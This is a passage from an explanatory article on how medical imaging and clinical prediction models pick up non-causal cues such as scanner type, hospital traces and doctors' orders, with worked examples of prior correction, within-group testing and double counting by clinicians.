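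A network can rely on the right part of an image but use the wrong feature of it. Networks trained to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina performed close to chance when the optic disc was hidden (AUC 0.58 with a mask that followed its exact outline and 0.44 with a rectangular one), and reached 0.78 when only the disc was visible. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups, healthy or ill, the AUC could reach 1.0. The network was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own.

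Other methods estimate how much each part of an image, or each recognisable concept, contributes to a prediction. Sourget and colleagues found that both a pacemaker and the heart itself raised their network's score for an enlarged heart, so the network seems to have added the cue to the other evidence in the image. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that "wiring", such as the leads of heart monitors, was one of the concepts a large model relied on most to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. These methods can identify a cue worth testing, but a high rank for wiring doesn't show whether the model would recognise an abnormal lung in a patient without wires.

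### Hospital traces in current pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at stained slices of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan these slices in slightly different ways, so the images contain traces of which hospital they came from. Many new diagnostic tools use *foundation models*, large networks that learn from vast numbers of unlabelled images before developers adapt them to particular tasks.

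Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured how strongly the hospital's traces influence 20 of these models. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images should get similar lists. For each image, the team found the five closest images of the same tissue type from other hospitals, at an average distance *d*₁, and the five closest images of a different type from the same hospital, at an average distance *d*₂. They then computed

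margin = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁)

The margin is positive if tissue type matters more than the hospital, and negative if the hospital matters more. In lymph-node images from two hospitals, the lists could be used to identify whether the tissue was cancerous with 93% to 99% accuracy, and which hospital it came from with 91% to 100% accuracy. For the typical image, tissue type mattered more in 13 of the models and the hospital in seven. The hospital mattered at least as much as tissue type for 12.9% of the images in the model with the highest typical margin, and for 99.3% in the model with the lowest.

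The team also ran a modern version of Zech's experiment with lopsided collections. They trained simple classifiers on each model's lists and strengthened the link between hospital and tissue type in steps, from none to complete, while keeping the number of images from each hospital and of each tissue type fixed. Then they tested the classifiers on balanced images, in which hospital and tissue type were unrelated. Classifiers that used models with lower margins lost more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three collections.

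These losses are harder to excuse than those of the pneumonia model in Indiana. A lung shadow is ambiguous, so a large difference in base rates should change what a doctor concludes from it, but tumour cells under a microscope are close to conclusive, so base rates should make hardly any difference. The lists also revealed the tissue type almost perfectly, so the information was available. The exception is when hospital and tissue type are completely linked in the training data, because the data then give no basis for using one over the other.

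Diagnostic errors follow the same pattern. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other cancers from the same hospital. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in all 20 models it examined. Corrections applied after training reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in that study, describes a model that confidently classified plainly malignant tissue as normal because the tissue came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

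### Testing within each level of the cue

The most direct test of a model is to measure its performance separately for each value of the cue. The table does this for the imaginary hospital and adds a model that uses the scanner correctly but reads the lungs badly. That model detects the lung finding in 70% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, instead of 80% and 20%.

| What the model uses | AUC, all patients | AUC within each scanner |
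|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Scanner and a poor reading of the lungs | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Lung finding only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scanner and lung finding | 0.86 | 0.80 |

On all patients together, the poor reader does almost as well as the model that reads the lungs properly and ignores the scanner. Within each scanner, it is clearly worse. Carrying out the test takes four steps:

1. Sort the test patients by the cue, for instance by scanner.
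2. Compute the AUC within each group.
3. Compare it with the AUC, on the same patients, of a model that could not gain from the cue, such as one trained only on images from that scanner.
4. Check the probabilities within each group against the actual frequency of the disease.

A model with an AUC of 0.5 in the second step has replaced the image with the cue. One that matches the comparison model in the third step has added the cue without losing any of the direct evidence. A score in between means that the cue has replaced part of that evidence. The comparison is necessary because a low AUC may only mean that the disease is hard to see.

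Bayesian inference requires giving the cue the right weight as well as using both kinds of evidence. The fourth step is needed because the AUC within a group doesn't depend on that weight. For patients with the lung finding, a model that counted the scanner twice would give probabilities of 84.2% and 12.9% on the two scanners instead of 72.7% and 30.8%, but its AUC within each scanner would still be 0.80.

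In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report figures of this kind for MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They trained simple classifiers on its image features to detect collapsed lungs in PadChest, whose images come from two makes of scanner. In the test set, 78 of the 10,800 images from Philips scanners showed a collapsed lung, but only 4 of the 10,970 from the other make did. Ranking by scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.73. The classifier scored 0.875 overall and 0.801 on the Philips images, so it had learned more than the scanner, but the overall figure overstates how well it recognised the disease. For enlarged hearts, which were about equally common in images from the two makes, the scores within each make (0.893 and 0.917) were close to the overall 0.905. Every classifier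 was poorly calibrated, so none would pass the fourth step.

The same study made the comparison for chest drains in the NIH collection. The AUC was 0.840 among images with a drain and 0.812 among those without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in an older model. However, another network supplied the drain labels for the healthy lungs, and when the team inspected five images, three that were labelled as having no drain had one.

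The test depends on accurate records and enough patients in each group. The score on PadChest's second make of scanner was 0.852, but that group had only four ill patients, so the score is very unreliable. Some collections can't be used for the test at all. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that in The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections of tissue images, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A developer who wants to test whether a model can tell two cancers apart therefore has to find images of both from the same laboratory.

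## Does the cue still mean the same where the model is used?

A model can give the scanner and the lungs exactly the right weight for its training hospital and still give wrong probabilities at the next one. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the worse Zech and colleagues' network did in Indiana. Such a result shows that something differed between the hospitals, but it doesn't identify the difference, and the remedy depends on that.

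### What can change between hospitals

Suppose a second hospital treats more severely ill patients, and therefore scans 80% of its patients at the bedside instead of half. The pneumonia rate is still 40% among patients scanned at the bedside and 10% among the rest, so the overall rate rises from 25% to 34%. The model that uses the scanner still gives every patient the right probability. The blind model gives patients with the lung finding a probability of 57.1%, but 67.3% of them now have pneumonia. Here, ignoring the cue makes a model unreliable. Dockès and colleagues call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the probability of the answer given the input does not.

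Now suppose a hospital buys portable scanners for every ward, and staff start using them on patients who could have walked to the radiology department. The pneumonia rate among patients scanned at the bedside falls, although pneumonia looks the same on the images. The model's probabilities for these patients become too high, but prior correction can fix them.

Prior correction can't account for a change in how often the finding appears in ill and healthy patients. If a new detector showed the finding in 60% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, instead of 80% and 20%, the finding's likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 2. The model would still use a ratio of 4, whatever base rate it started from.

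The model has no base rate for a scanner that was absent from the training data, and may treat its images like those from the bedside scanner, like those from the fixed one, or as something in between. Reweighting can't help, because there are no cases from that scanner to weight.

| What changes | Are the model's probabilities still right? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients on each scanner | Yes | None needed |
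| Pneumonia rate on each scanner | No | Prior correction for each scanner |
| How pneumonia looks on a scanner | No | Labelled images from that scanner |
| A scanner absent from the training data | Unpredictable | Labelled images from that scanner |

A hospital's overall pneumonia rate isn't enough to tell these cases apart. An increase from 25% to 34% might mean more bedside patients, or more pneumonia among the same mix of patients. If the hospital with 80% bedside scans applied prior correction for the increase, it would multiply every patient's odds of pneumonia by 1.55. That would raise a correct estimate of 72.7% to 80.5%, and a correct estimate of 30.8% to 40.7%.

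### Prior correction for each scanner

Let *v* be the scanner, *x* the rest of the image, and πᵥ the pneumonia rate on that scanner in the training data. By Bayes' rule, a model that uses both correctly gives a patient the odds

old odds = πᵥ / (1 − πᵥ) × P(*x* | ill, *v*) / P(*x* | healthy, *v*)

If the new hospital has a rate of π′ᵥ on that scanner and the disease looks the same, only the first factor changes. Replacing it gives

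new odds = old odds × [π′ᵥ / (1 − π′ᵥ)] ÷ [πᵥ / (1 − πᵥ)]

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) derive an equivalent formula for demographic groups whose disease rates change by different amounts. They also prove that under this kind of shift, a model's AUC within each group stays the same, as do the shares of ill and healthy patients it flags at a fixed cut-off. However, its predicted probabilities no longer match how often patients in each group are ill.

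Suppose a third hospital scans everyone at the bedside, and 10% of its patients have pneumonia. Out of 1,000 patients, 80 of the 100 with pneumonia and 180 of the 900 without it have the finding, so the correct probability of pneumonia for a patient with the finding is 80/260, or 30.8%. The model's uncorrected odds are 8/3, which is a probability of 72.7%.

| Correction | Odds multiplied by | Probability given the finding |
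|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 72.7% |
| From the overall training rate (25%) to 10% | 1/3 | 47.1% |
| From the bedside training rate (40%) to 10% | 1/6 | 30.8% |

Both corrections use the right figure for the new hospital and differ only in the old rate they remove. The model used a rate of 40% for bedside images, so removing 25% corrects only part of the error. A hospital could therefore measure its own pneumonia rate perfectly and still get wrong probabilities because the developer had published only one rate for the whole training set. For the blind model, which used 25% for everyone, the overall correction takes 57.1% to exactly 30.8%.

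The rates to be corrected can differ widely within one hospital. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the share of *E. coli* samples susceptible to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% across hospital units. A single hospital-wide rate would have been badly wrong for some of those units.

Prior correction also carries over any mistakes the model was already making. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log odds stays the same size after the correction, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. For example, a model that gives twice the correct odds will output 9.5% for a patient whose true probability of disease is 5%. If the disease becomes common enough to raise that true probability to 50%, the corrected model will output 66.7%, and the error will have grown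 from less than five percentage points to nearly seventeen.

### When an uncorrected cue is still better than none

If a hospital doesn't know that it needs to correct anything, the choice is between a model with an outdated cue and a model without the cue. Both have the same accuracy on bedside images, because at a 50% cut-off both flag exactly the patients with the finding. Their probabilities differ, though, and squared error measures how far those are from the actual outcomes.

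Let *q* be the new pneumonia rate among bedside patients. A model that outputs *a* when the finding is present and *b* when it is absent has an expected squared error of

*q* × [0.8(1 − *a*)² + 0.2(1 − *b*)²] + (1 − *q*) × [0.2*a*² + 0.8*b*²]

For the model that uses the scanner, *a* is 0.727 and *b* is 0.143, which gives 0.206*q* + 0.122(1 − *q*). For the blind model, *a* is 0.571 and *b* is 0.077, which gives 0.317*q* + 0.070(1 − *q*). The two expressions are equal when 0.111*q* = 0.052(1 − *q*), which means *q* is about 32%.

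| Pneumonia rate, bedside patients | Scanner used, uncorrected | Scanner ignored | Scanner used, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (as in training) | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.156 |
| 32% | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| 25% | 0.143 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 10% | 0.131 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

The break-even rate is about halfway between the rates assumed for these patients in the two models, 40% in one and 25% in the other. The model whose assumed rate is closer to the true rate tends to do better. On the fixed scanner, the same calculation gives a break-even rate of about 16.5%, and using the cue is better when the true rate is below that.

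An outdated base rate matters less when the direct evidence is strong. With the near-conclusive finding considered earlier, the uncorrected model's estimate would be only about seven points too high in the hospital where 10% of patients are ill, and few doctors would act differently because of that.

### Whether non-causal cues hold up in new populations

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied how often real cues change enough to do harm. They used 16 prediction tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes and predicting income or hospital readmission. The data were tables of facts about people, not images. For each task, they trained models on one population and tested them on another. In the diabetes task, for example, the populations differed by race.

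They sorted the features by their likely causal relation to the answer. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as only "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also make people gain weight. They then compared models given only the causes with models given all the features.

In every task, models given all the features were more accurate than models given only the causal ones, in both the old and new populations. Their accuracy also fell no more from the old population to the new. In all five tasks with features that were plainly effects of the outcome, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new population. Special methods such as invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary models trained on the features that were at least arguably causal.

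This is good evidence against using only causes, but using only causes is a stricter rule than using only stable cues. The stricter rule would fail for X-rays, because the lung shadow is an effect of the disease. The comparison was also uneven. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, only five of 7,491 features counted as causes, and in seven of the 16 tasks the models given only causes often did little more than predict the most common answer. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory behind causal methods. In their own simulations, causal features did best once the shift was strong enough, and they name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, the setting of the asthma example, as a task where such methods may help.

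In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied by using Nastl and Hardt's own measurements to check which features had changed in three of the datasets where the full models had the largest lead. Many of the features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, had changed their relation to the answer the most, while many of the non-causal ones had barely changed. If so, the full models did better because they had more stable cues, and we can learn little from the result about what happens when a non-causal cue becomes unstable.

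To show that case, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

*y* = *ax* + *s*(**b** · **r**) + noise

where *x* is a cause, **r** is a set of non-causal features, and *s* controls how the non-causal features relate to the answer. They trained models with *s* = 1. When *s* was still 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better. When they reversed the relation by setting *s* to −1, the model with only *x* did better.

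The same equation shows how much the non-causal features' influence can change before the full model becomes less accurate than the causal one. Suppose that the noise has variance 1, that **b** · **r** averages zero with variance *V*, and that it is independent of *x*. The full model's expected squared error is then 1 + (1 − *s*)²*V*, and the causal model's is 1 + *s*²*V*. The full model is therefore more accurate as long as the non-causal features keep more than half of their original influence (*s* > 1/2). This threshold resembles the break-even rate for the bedside scanner. However, the full model's error is 3*V* higher than the causal model's if the influence completely reverses (*s* = −1), and only *V* lower if nothing changes (*s* = 1).

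*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more drastic simulation. An object's shape determined the label, and its colour matched the label in 98% of the training cases but only 2% of the test cases. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14%, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%. Reversals like this are easy to program, but they also occur in real data. In the Stanford X-rays, for example, the view that portable machines take was associated with less pneumonia. Neither simulation shows how common real reversals are.

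Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) explain Nastl and Hardt's result differently in *When Shift Happens*. They argue that an unrecorded factor that varies from place to place often influences both the features and the answer. A state's economic policies, for instance, may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. A feature that reflects the hidden factor carries information about local conditions, so it can improve predictions in a new place even if it causes nothing. In one simulation, a model that used only the causal feature got the direction of its effect wrong, and adding a feature that reflected the hidden factor improved the predictions.

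In the hospital example, the hidden factor is how ill the patient is, and the choice of scanner reflects it. Reddy and colleagues' argument therefore supports using the scanner as a cue when a hospital has sicker patients but chooses scanners in the same way, as in the hospital with 80% bedside scans. It doesn't support this when a hospital chooses scanners differently, because a bedside scan then no longer indicates the same degree of illness.

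Reddy and colleagues' figures suggest that clearly non-causal features give only a small advantage. With XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, average accuracy in new populations was 69.9% with causal features only, 76.7% with the arguably causal features added and 77.0% with all features. For a simple neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Most of the gain came from features that may well be causes. These averages cover randomly chosen model settings, so Nastl and Hardt's tuned models are a better guide to what is achievable. Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure how much the relation between features and answer had shifted in eight datasets. For seven of them, they report values of about 2, but the quantity can't exceed 1 bit when the answer is yes or no, so those values can't be used to measure the shift.

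On balance, the tabular evidence favours keeping a cue unless there is a particular reason to expect its relation to the answer to change much. The case for keeping a scanner as a cue is weaker than for most of these features, because its relation to disease depends on hospital policy.

### Base rates in real hospitals

Disease rates differ between hospitals. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested the hChestXR system at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. All 940 patients had also had a CT scan, which the researchers used to confirm what the X-rays showed. Fluid around the lungs was visible on 4.3% of the X-rays at one hospital and 32.9% at another. The share of the system's fluid alarms that were correct ranged from 14% to 89% across the four hospitals.

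Differences in base rates alone could produce much of that range. Overall, the system detected 84% of the cases of fluid and correctly cleared 87% of the other patients. If both figures had been the same at every hospital, about 23% of its alarms would have been correct where fluid was rarest and 76% where it was most common. But the detection rate ranged from 69% to 91% across hospitals, and the share of other patients correctly cleared ranged from 81% to 95%. A change in the base rate alone would not alter either figure, so other differences, such as the equipment or the severity of the cases, probably also affected the results. The numbers are small, with only 13 cases of fluid at the hospital where it was rarest, and patients who need a CT scan are not typical of everyone who has an X-ray.

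The study can't show whether the system relied on the scanner. The researchers had only the system's yes-or-no outputs, so they could not check its probabilities or test a correction. A hospital that receives only such outputs is in the same position.

Few medical imaging researchers used to adjust for base rates. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) looked at 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 and found one that explicitly mentioned recalibrating a model. They then trained networks on 30 medical imaging tasks and tested them on sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. The networks' calibration worsened as the class frequencies moved further from those in the development data.

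*Temperature scaling*, a popular remedy that divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, did not solve this. Godau and colleagues also added a constant for each class and fitted both adjustments with weights based on the expected rates. This method kept the calibration error close to zero, even when the expected rates were slightly wrong, and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. However, they created the shifts by selecting from existing images, so the disease looked the same before and after. Their results show how well prior correction works when its main assumption is true.

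Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested this correction on models that predict from a patient's records whether an infection will resist a given antibiotic, before the laboratory results arrive. They trained on three American hospital systems and tested on a fourth, holding out each of the four in turn. They measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Correcting for the held-out system's resistance rate reduced the error in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the average error across all 20 fell from 0.044 to 0.033. In the five comparisons where the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points, the average error fell from 0.061 to 0.037.

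Even where base rates had clearly shifted, prior correction left more than half of the error. A working hospital might gain less from it, because the researchers used the actual resistance rate in the test data, while a hospital would have to estimate its rate from older records. Prior correction also can't help when a model gets worse at ranking patients, because it leaves their order unchanged. When a model trained only at Stanford was tested at a hospital in North Carolina, its AUC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.838 to 0.738 for vancomycin resistance.

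The team also found that including a patient's hospital as an input to a model changed the typical AUC by less than 0.001. They calculated the AUC within each hospital, so this small change doesn't mean that the hospital carries no information.

### Estimating the new rates without diagnoses

A new hospital usually has plenty of images before it has confirmed diagnoses. It can try to estimate its base rate from the model's own predictions, using a method called expectation–maximisation:

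1. Start with the base rate that the model assumes.
2. Apply prior correction to every prediction, using the current estimate of the new base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. This average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the hospital that scans everyone at the bedside, the estimate starts at 40%, falls to 29.5%, then 23.3%, then 19.5%, and settles at the correct 10%. Asiaee and Aryan run such a procedure separately for each group. In their experiments, this step did not limit the results when each group had 500 or more unlabelled cases. They had built their test data so that, within each group, the features of ill people and of healthy people each stayed the same.

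The method can fail badly without that condition. Suppose the same hospital has the new detector, which shows the finding in 60% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The finding then appears in 33% of the images, and the procedure converges to a pneumonia rate of 21.7% instead of the true 10%. The corrected model gives patients with the finding a 52.5% probability of pneumonia, when the true probability is 18.2%. Correcting with the true base rate would have given 30.8%, which is still too high but much closer.

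In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested the method on text under conditions that favoured it. They resampled five collections of labelled texts so that only the frequencies of the labels changed. For Jev, a commercial decision model, the method reduced calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no clear effect on the other three.

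Labelled examples helped far more than the method alone. On hate speech, the method alone reduced Jev's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.254, but the error fell to 0.071 when the team first recalibrated the model on labelled examples. Those examples came from before the shift, so most of the error was ordinary miscalibration rather than a result of changed base rates. If a new model gives a hospital poor probabilities, the cause may not be a difference in its patients.

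Jev had not been trained on these tasks, so Iqbal and colleagues took the base rate built into its predictions to be its average prediction on earlier examples. When they used the true label frequencies instead, calibration on financial news and hate speech was worse than with no correction. As with the bedside scanner, the rate to remove is the one built into the model's predictions, even if that rate was never true.

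### Labelled cases or a limit on the change

Labelled cases from the new hospital would settle most of the dispute about a particular cue. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes how to correct a model's predictions using a small labelled sample, or pilot. The method adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction, chosen so that the average corrected prediction equals the share of pilot patients who turned out to be ill. It then tests the result on other patients without changing the constant.

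For the scanner, this would require a separate constant for each machine. In the hospital that scans everyone at the bedside, the model's average prediction is 29.5% and the true rate is 10%. The constant that brings the average prediction down to the true rate is the logarithm of 1/6, the same correction as before. Calculating it from the pilot doesn't require knowing the pneumonia rates in the training data, so this also works when the developer has published only one overall rate.

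The pilot can be small if it only has to measure a base rate. With 200 randomly chosen bedside patients, an estimate near 40% would usually be within seven percentage points of the truth, which is enough to tell whether the rate is still above the break-even point of 32%. Checking that the disease looks the same needs a larger pilot. If 10% of the patients are ill, a pilot of 200 contains about 20 cases of pneumonia. The share of those cases with the finding could easily be 17 points off by chance, so the hospital might not notice a fall from 80% to 65%. Some diagnoses also take a long time to confirm. An example in the audit is whether a patient has a certain event within two years, and the base rate may change again in that time.

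Without labelled cases, a hospital or developer can still decide whether to use the cue, provided they know how far the base rate could move. If records from many similar hospitals show that pneumonia never affects fewer than 35% of bedside patients, the uncorrected cue is better than no cue in all of them. If the rate could be anywhere between 25% and 40%, the choice hardly matters, because the two models' squared errors differ by at most about 0.013. If the rate could fall to 10%, using the cue could raise squared error by 0.036 or lower it by 0.013, so a cautious developer would leave the cue out or insist on a pilot.

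Such a limit has to be based on knowledge of how hospitals choose their scanners, since data from the training hospital can't show what another hospital will do. It may also become outdated if hospital policy changes, or if the model's alerts influence which patients staff consider too ill to move.

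## Who else has already used the cue?

A model can have the right base rate for every scanner and still leave a doctor with the wrong probability. Doctors usually combine a model's output with what they know about the patient, which often includes the cue the model has already used.

### Counting the scanner twice

In the imaginary hospital, the model that uses the scanner gives a bedside patient with the lung finding a 72.7% probability of pneumonia. Suppose the doctor thinks that the software looks only at the lungs. She knows that 25% of the hospital's X-rayed patients have pneumonia, and that the rate is 40% among those scanned at the bedside. She might reason as follows:

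1. The software's 72.7% is odds of 8/3, while an average patient's odds are 1/3.
2. The image must therefore have multiplied the odds by 8/3 ÷ 1/3 = 8.
3. This patient had a bedside scan, so the odds before the X-ray were 2/3, not 1/3.
4. The odds are now 2/3 × 8 = 16/3, a probability of 84.2%.

The mistake is in the second step. The lung finding multiplies the odds by only 4. The remaining factor of 2 is the difference between a bedside patient and an average one, and the doctor applies it again in the third step. On the fixed scanner, the same reasoning lowers the estimate for a patient with the finding from 30.8% to 12.9%, because it also counts the lower base rate twice.

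The table shows the doctor's final probability estimates for patients with the finding. The correct probabilities are 72.7% at the bedside and 30.8% on the fixed scanner.

| | Doctor accepts the output | Doctor adjusts it for the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the scanner | 57.1% on both | 72.7% bedside, 30.8% fixed |
| Model uses the scanner | 72.7% bedside, 30.8% fixed | 84.2% bedside, 12.9% fixed |

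Either model can lead to the right answer, depending on who reads the output. The principle of total evidence requires someone to account for the scanner once. If the doctor will do so anyway, the model that ignores the scanner suits her better.

Counting the scanner twice can lead to worse treatment decisions. Suppose a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the doctor should treat anyone whose probability is above 20%. With the correct probabilities, she would treat patients who have the finding, whichever scanner was used. With the double count, she puts bedside patients *without* the finding at 25% instead of 14.3%, and patients on the fixed scanner *with* the finding at 12.9%. She then treats all 500 bedside patients and none of the others, so the lung finding no longer affects her decisions. This produces 300 false alarms and 50 missed cases. If each false alarm counts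 as 1 and each missed case as 4, the total harm is 500 instead of 350.

### A simulated doctor

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this problem with their hip X-rays, using an image model that had picked up traces of patient and hospital variables. They used *naive Bayes* in place of a doctor, which combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent once the diagnosis is known. They argue that a doctor who can't see how the image model works would combine the evidence in much the same way. For comparison, they trained a single model on the image and the other variables together, so it could learn where the information overlapped.

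| AUC for hip fracture | Without the image | Image added afterwards | Modelled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient facts | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient facts and hospital variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The simulated doctor did better with the image model than without it, and only slightly worse than the joint model. Double counting the image may explain only part of that gap, since naive Bayes also ignores any overlap among the patient facts.

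However, a small drop in AUC can come with a large rise in cost. In the imaginary hospital, the double count lowers the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.83 but raises the cost from 350 to 500. The simulation also involved no people, and a real doctor might give the software's output more weight than naive Bayes does, or ignore it.

Badgeley and colleagues say that a system that makes the diagnosis by itself can benefit from patient and hospital cues, whether or not anyone knows it uses them. They consider the same behaviour undesirable in software that gives a radiologist an image score to weigh against the patient's history, because the radiologist can't tell how much of the score is new evidence.

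### Cues that record a doctor's suspicion

A doctor can find out which scanner took an X-ray, but other cues are harder to separate from what she knows because they come from her own judgement. If she is worried about a patient, she may order a blood test in the middle of the night, and the hour of the order predicts that the patient will do badly.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) found that a lab test's timing often predicts death better than its result. Their paper, *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, covers 272 types of test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their result was abnormal, with 93.0% surviving after a low count and 91.4% after a high one. For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test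 was ordered at all was associated with survival.

Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't discard this information as noise, because a 4 am order reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, which usually appear nowhere else in the record. For 127 of the 210 tests whose repeat orders they could study, a model predicted survival best when it used both the result and the timing. They suggest that insurers could use such patterns to estimate life expectancy. They also acknowledge that the hour may carry some biological information, because certain blood values vary over the day.

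The doctor who ordered the test is in a different position from the insurer. Let *y* be the outcome, *o* the order and *s* the doctor's suspicion. If the order is related to the outcome only through her suspicion, then

P(*y* | *o*) ≠ P(*y*), but P(*y* | *s*, *o*) = P(*y* | *s*)

The doctor's order is evidence for someone who doesn't know what she thinks, but it gives her no new information. It would do her no harm if she recognised it as her own, but it reaches her as part of a computer's risk score, which looks like a second opinion. The use of a bedside scanner is partly the same kind of cue, since staff chose it because they thought the patient was too ill to move.

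In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues tested how well a model can predict patient outcomes from clinicians' actions, without test results or vital signs. They used billing records from 42.9 million American hospital admissions, which listed what staff ordered and did on the first day and basic facts about the patient and the admission. The model's AUC was 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for published models that used full medical records. The figures were 0.82 and 0.86 for long stays, and 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days.

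The comparison is rough, because the published models came from two other hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. It shows that clinicians' actions contain much of the information needed for these predictions, but not that the full-record models relied on them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how such reliance could mislead. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The result is normal, so she rules the condition out, but the model still rates the patient as high-risk because she ordered the test. She may then order more tests to find the reason for the high rating, even though it reflects only the suspicion she has just ruled out.

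### Sepsis alerts before treatment begins

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, provides a test of this concern. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic that updates each patient's sepsis risk every 20 minutes. Its inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers therefore also scored the model using only its predictions from before the first such order. They did the same for their own simple model, which used vital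 signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

| Predictions included | AUC, Epic's model | AUC, model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | – |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Epic's model was no better than guessing at predicting sepsis before staff acted. At the hospital's alert threshold, it had flagged only 20% of sepsis cases by that point, and 95% of its alerts were false.

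Only part of the decline is due to reliance on doctors' orders. The model without orders also lost 0.09, presumably because predicting earlier is harder and leaves less data. Epic's model lost 0.15 over the same interval, so the extra 0.06 is a better guide to how much it depended on the orders. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that organisations using the model in clinical settings had published evidence that it helped patients. The model could depend on doctors' orders and still help patients, since an alert might prompt a nurse or a second doctor who did not share the first doctor's suspicion.

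The definition of sepsis used in training contributes to the problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition that many models learn to predict. A model could therefore predict that moment several hours ahead and still alert these clinicians after they would have recommended treatment.

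A prediction made earlier may still draw on somebody's judgement. Belfer summarises a study of more than 2.3 million visits to children's emergency departments, in which models used the first four hours of data to predict sepsis before any organ had begun to fail. One input was the triage level, which reflects a nurse's assessment of how urgent the case is. That assessment could be useful new information for a doctor who has not yet seen the child.

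### Measuring what the testing pattern contributes

Designers can limit how much of this suspicion reaches a model, then measure what remains. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) used blood tests from 3,905 cancer patients to predict 162 complications over the next two years. They kept only 39 routine measurements, which laboratories usually run in fixed panels. A sodium value therefore shows that somebody ordered the panel, not that they suspected a sodium problem. They also filled in missing values so that the model couldn't see which tests staff had ordered on a given day.

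The model still had information on how many days had measurements and how far apart they were. A model with only this kind of information averaged an AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. When the team swapped the measurements around, so that one substance's values appeared under another's name, the AUC fell to 0.57 even though the testing pattern was unchanged. The full model therefore depended heavily on the results themselves. But the testing pattern alone achieved about 64% of the full model's improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5), and some of its information about the patients probably overlapped with the results.

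The team also left out complications recorded within 90 days of the tests, because doctors might already have been investigating them when they ordered the tests. The AUC hardly changed for death but fell by 0.06 for bacterial infections. This makes it less likely that the model was mainly detecting diagnoses in progress, at least for the slower complications.

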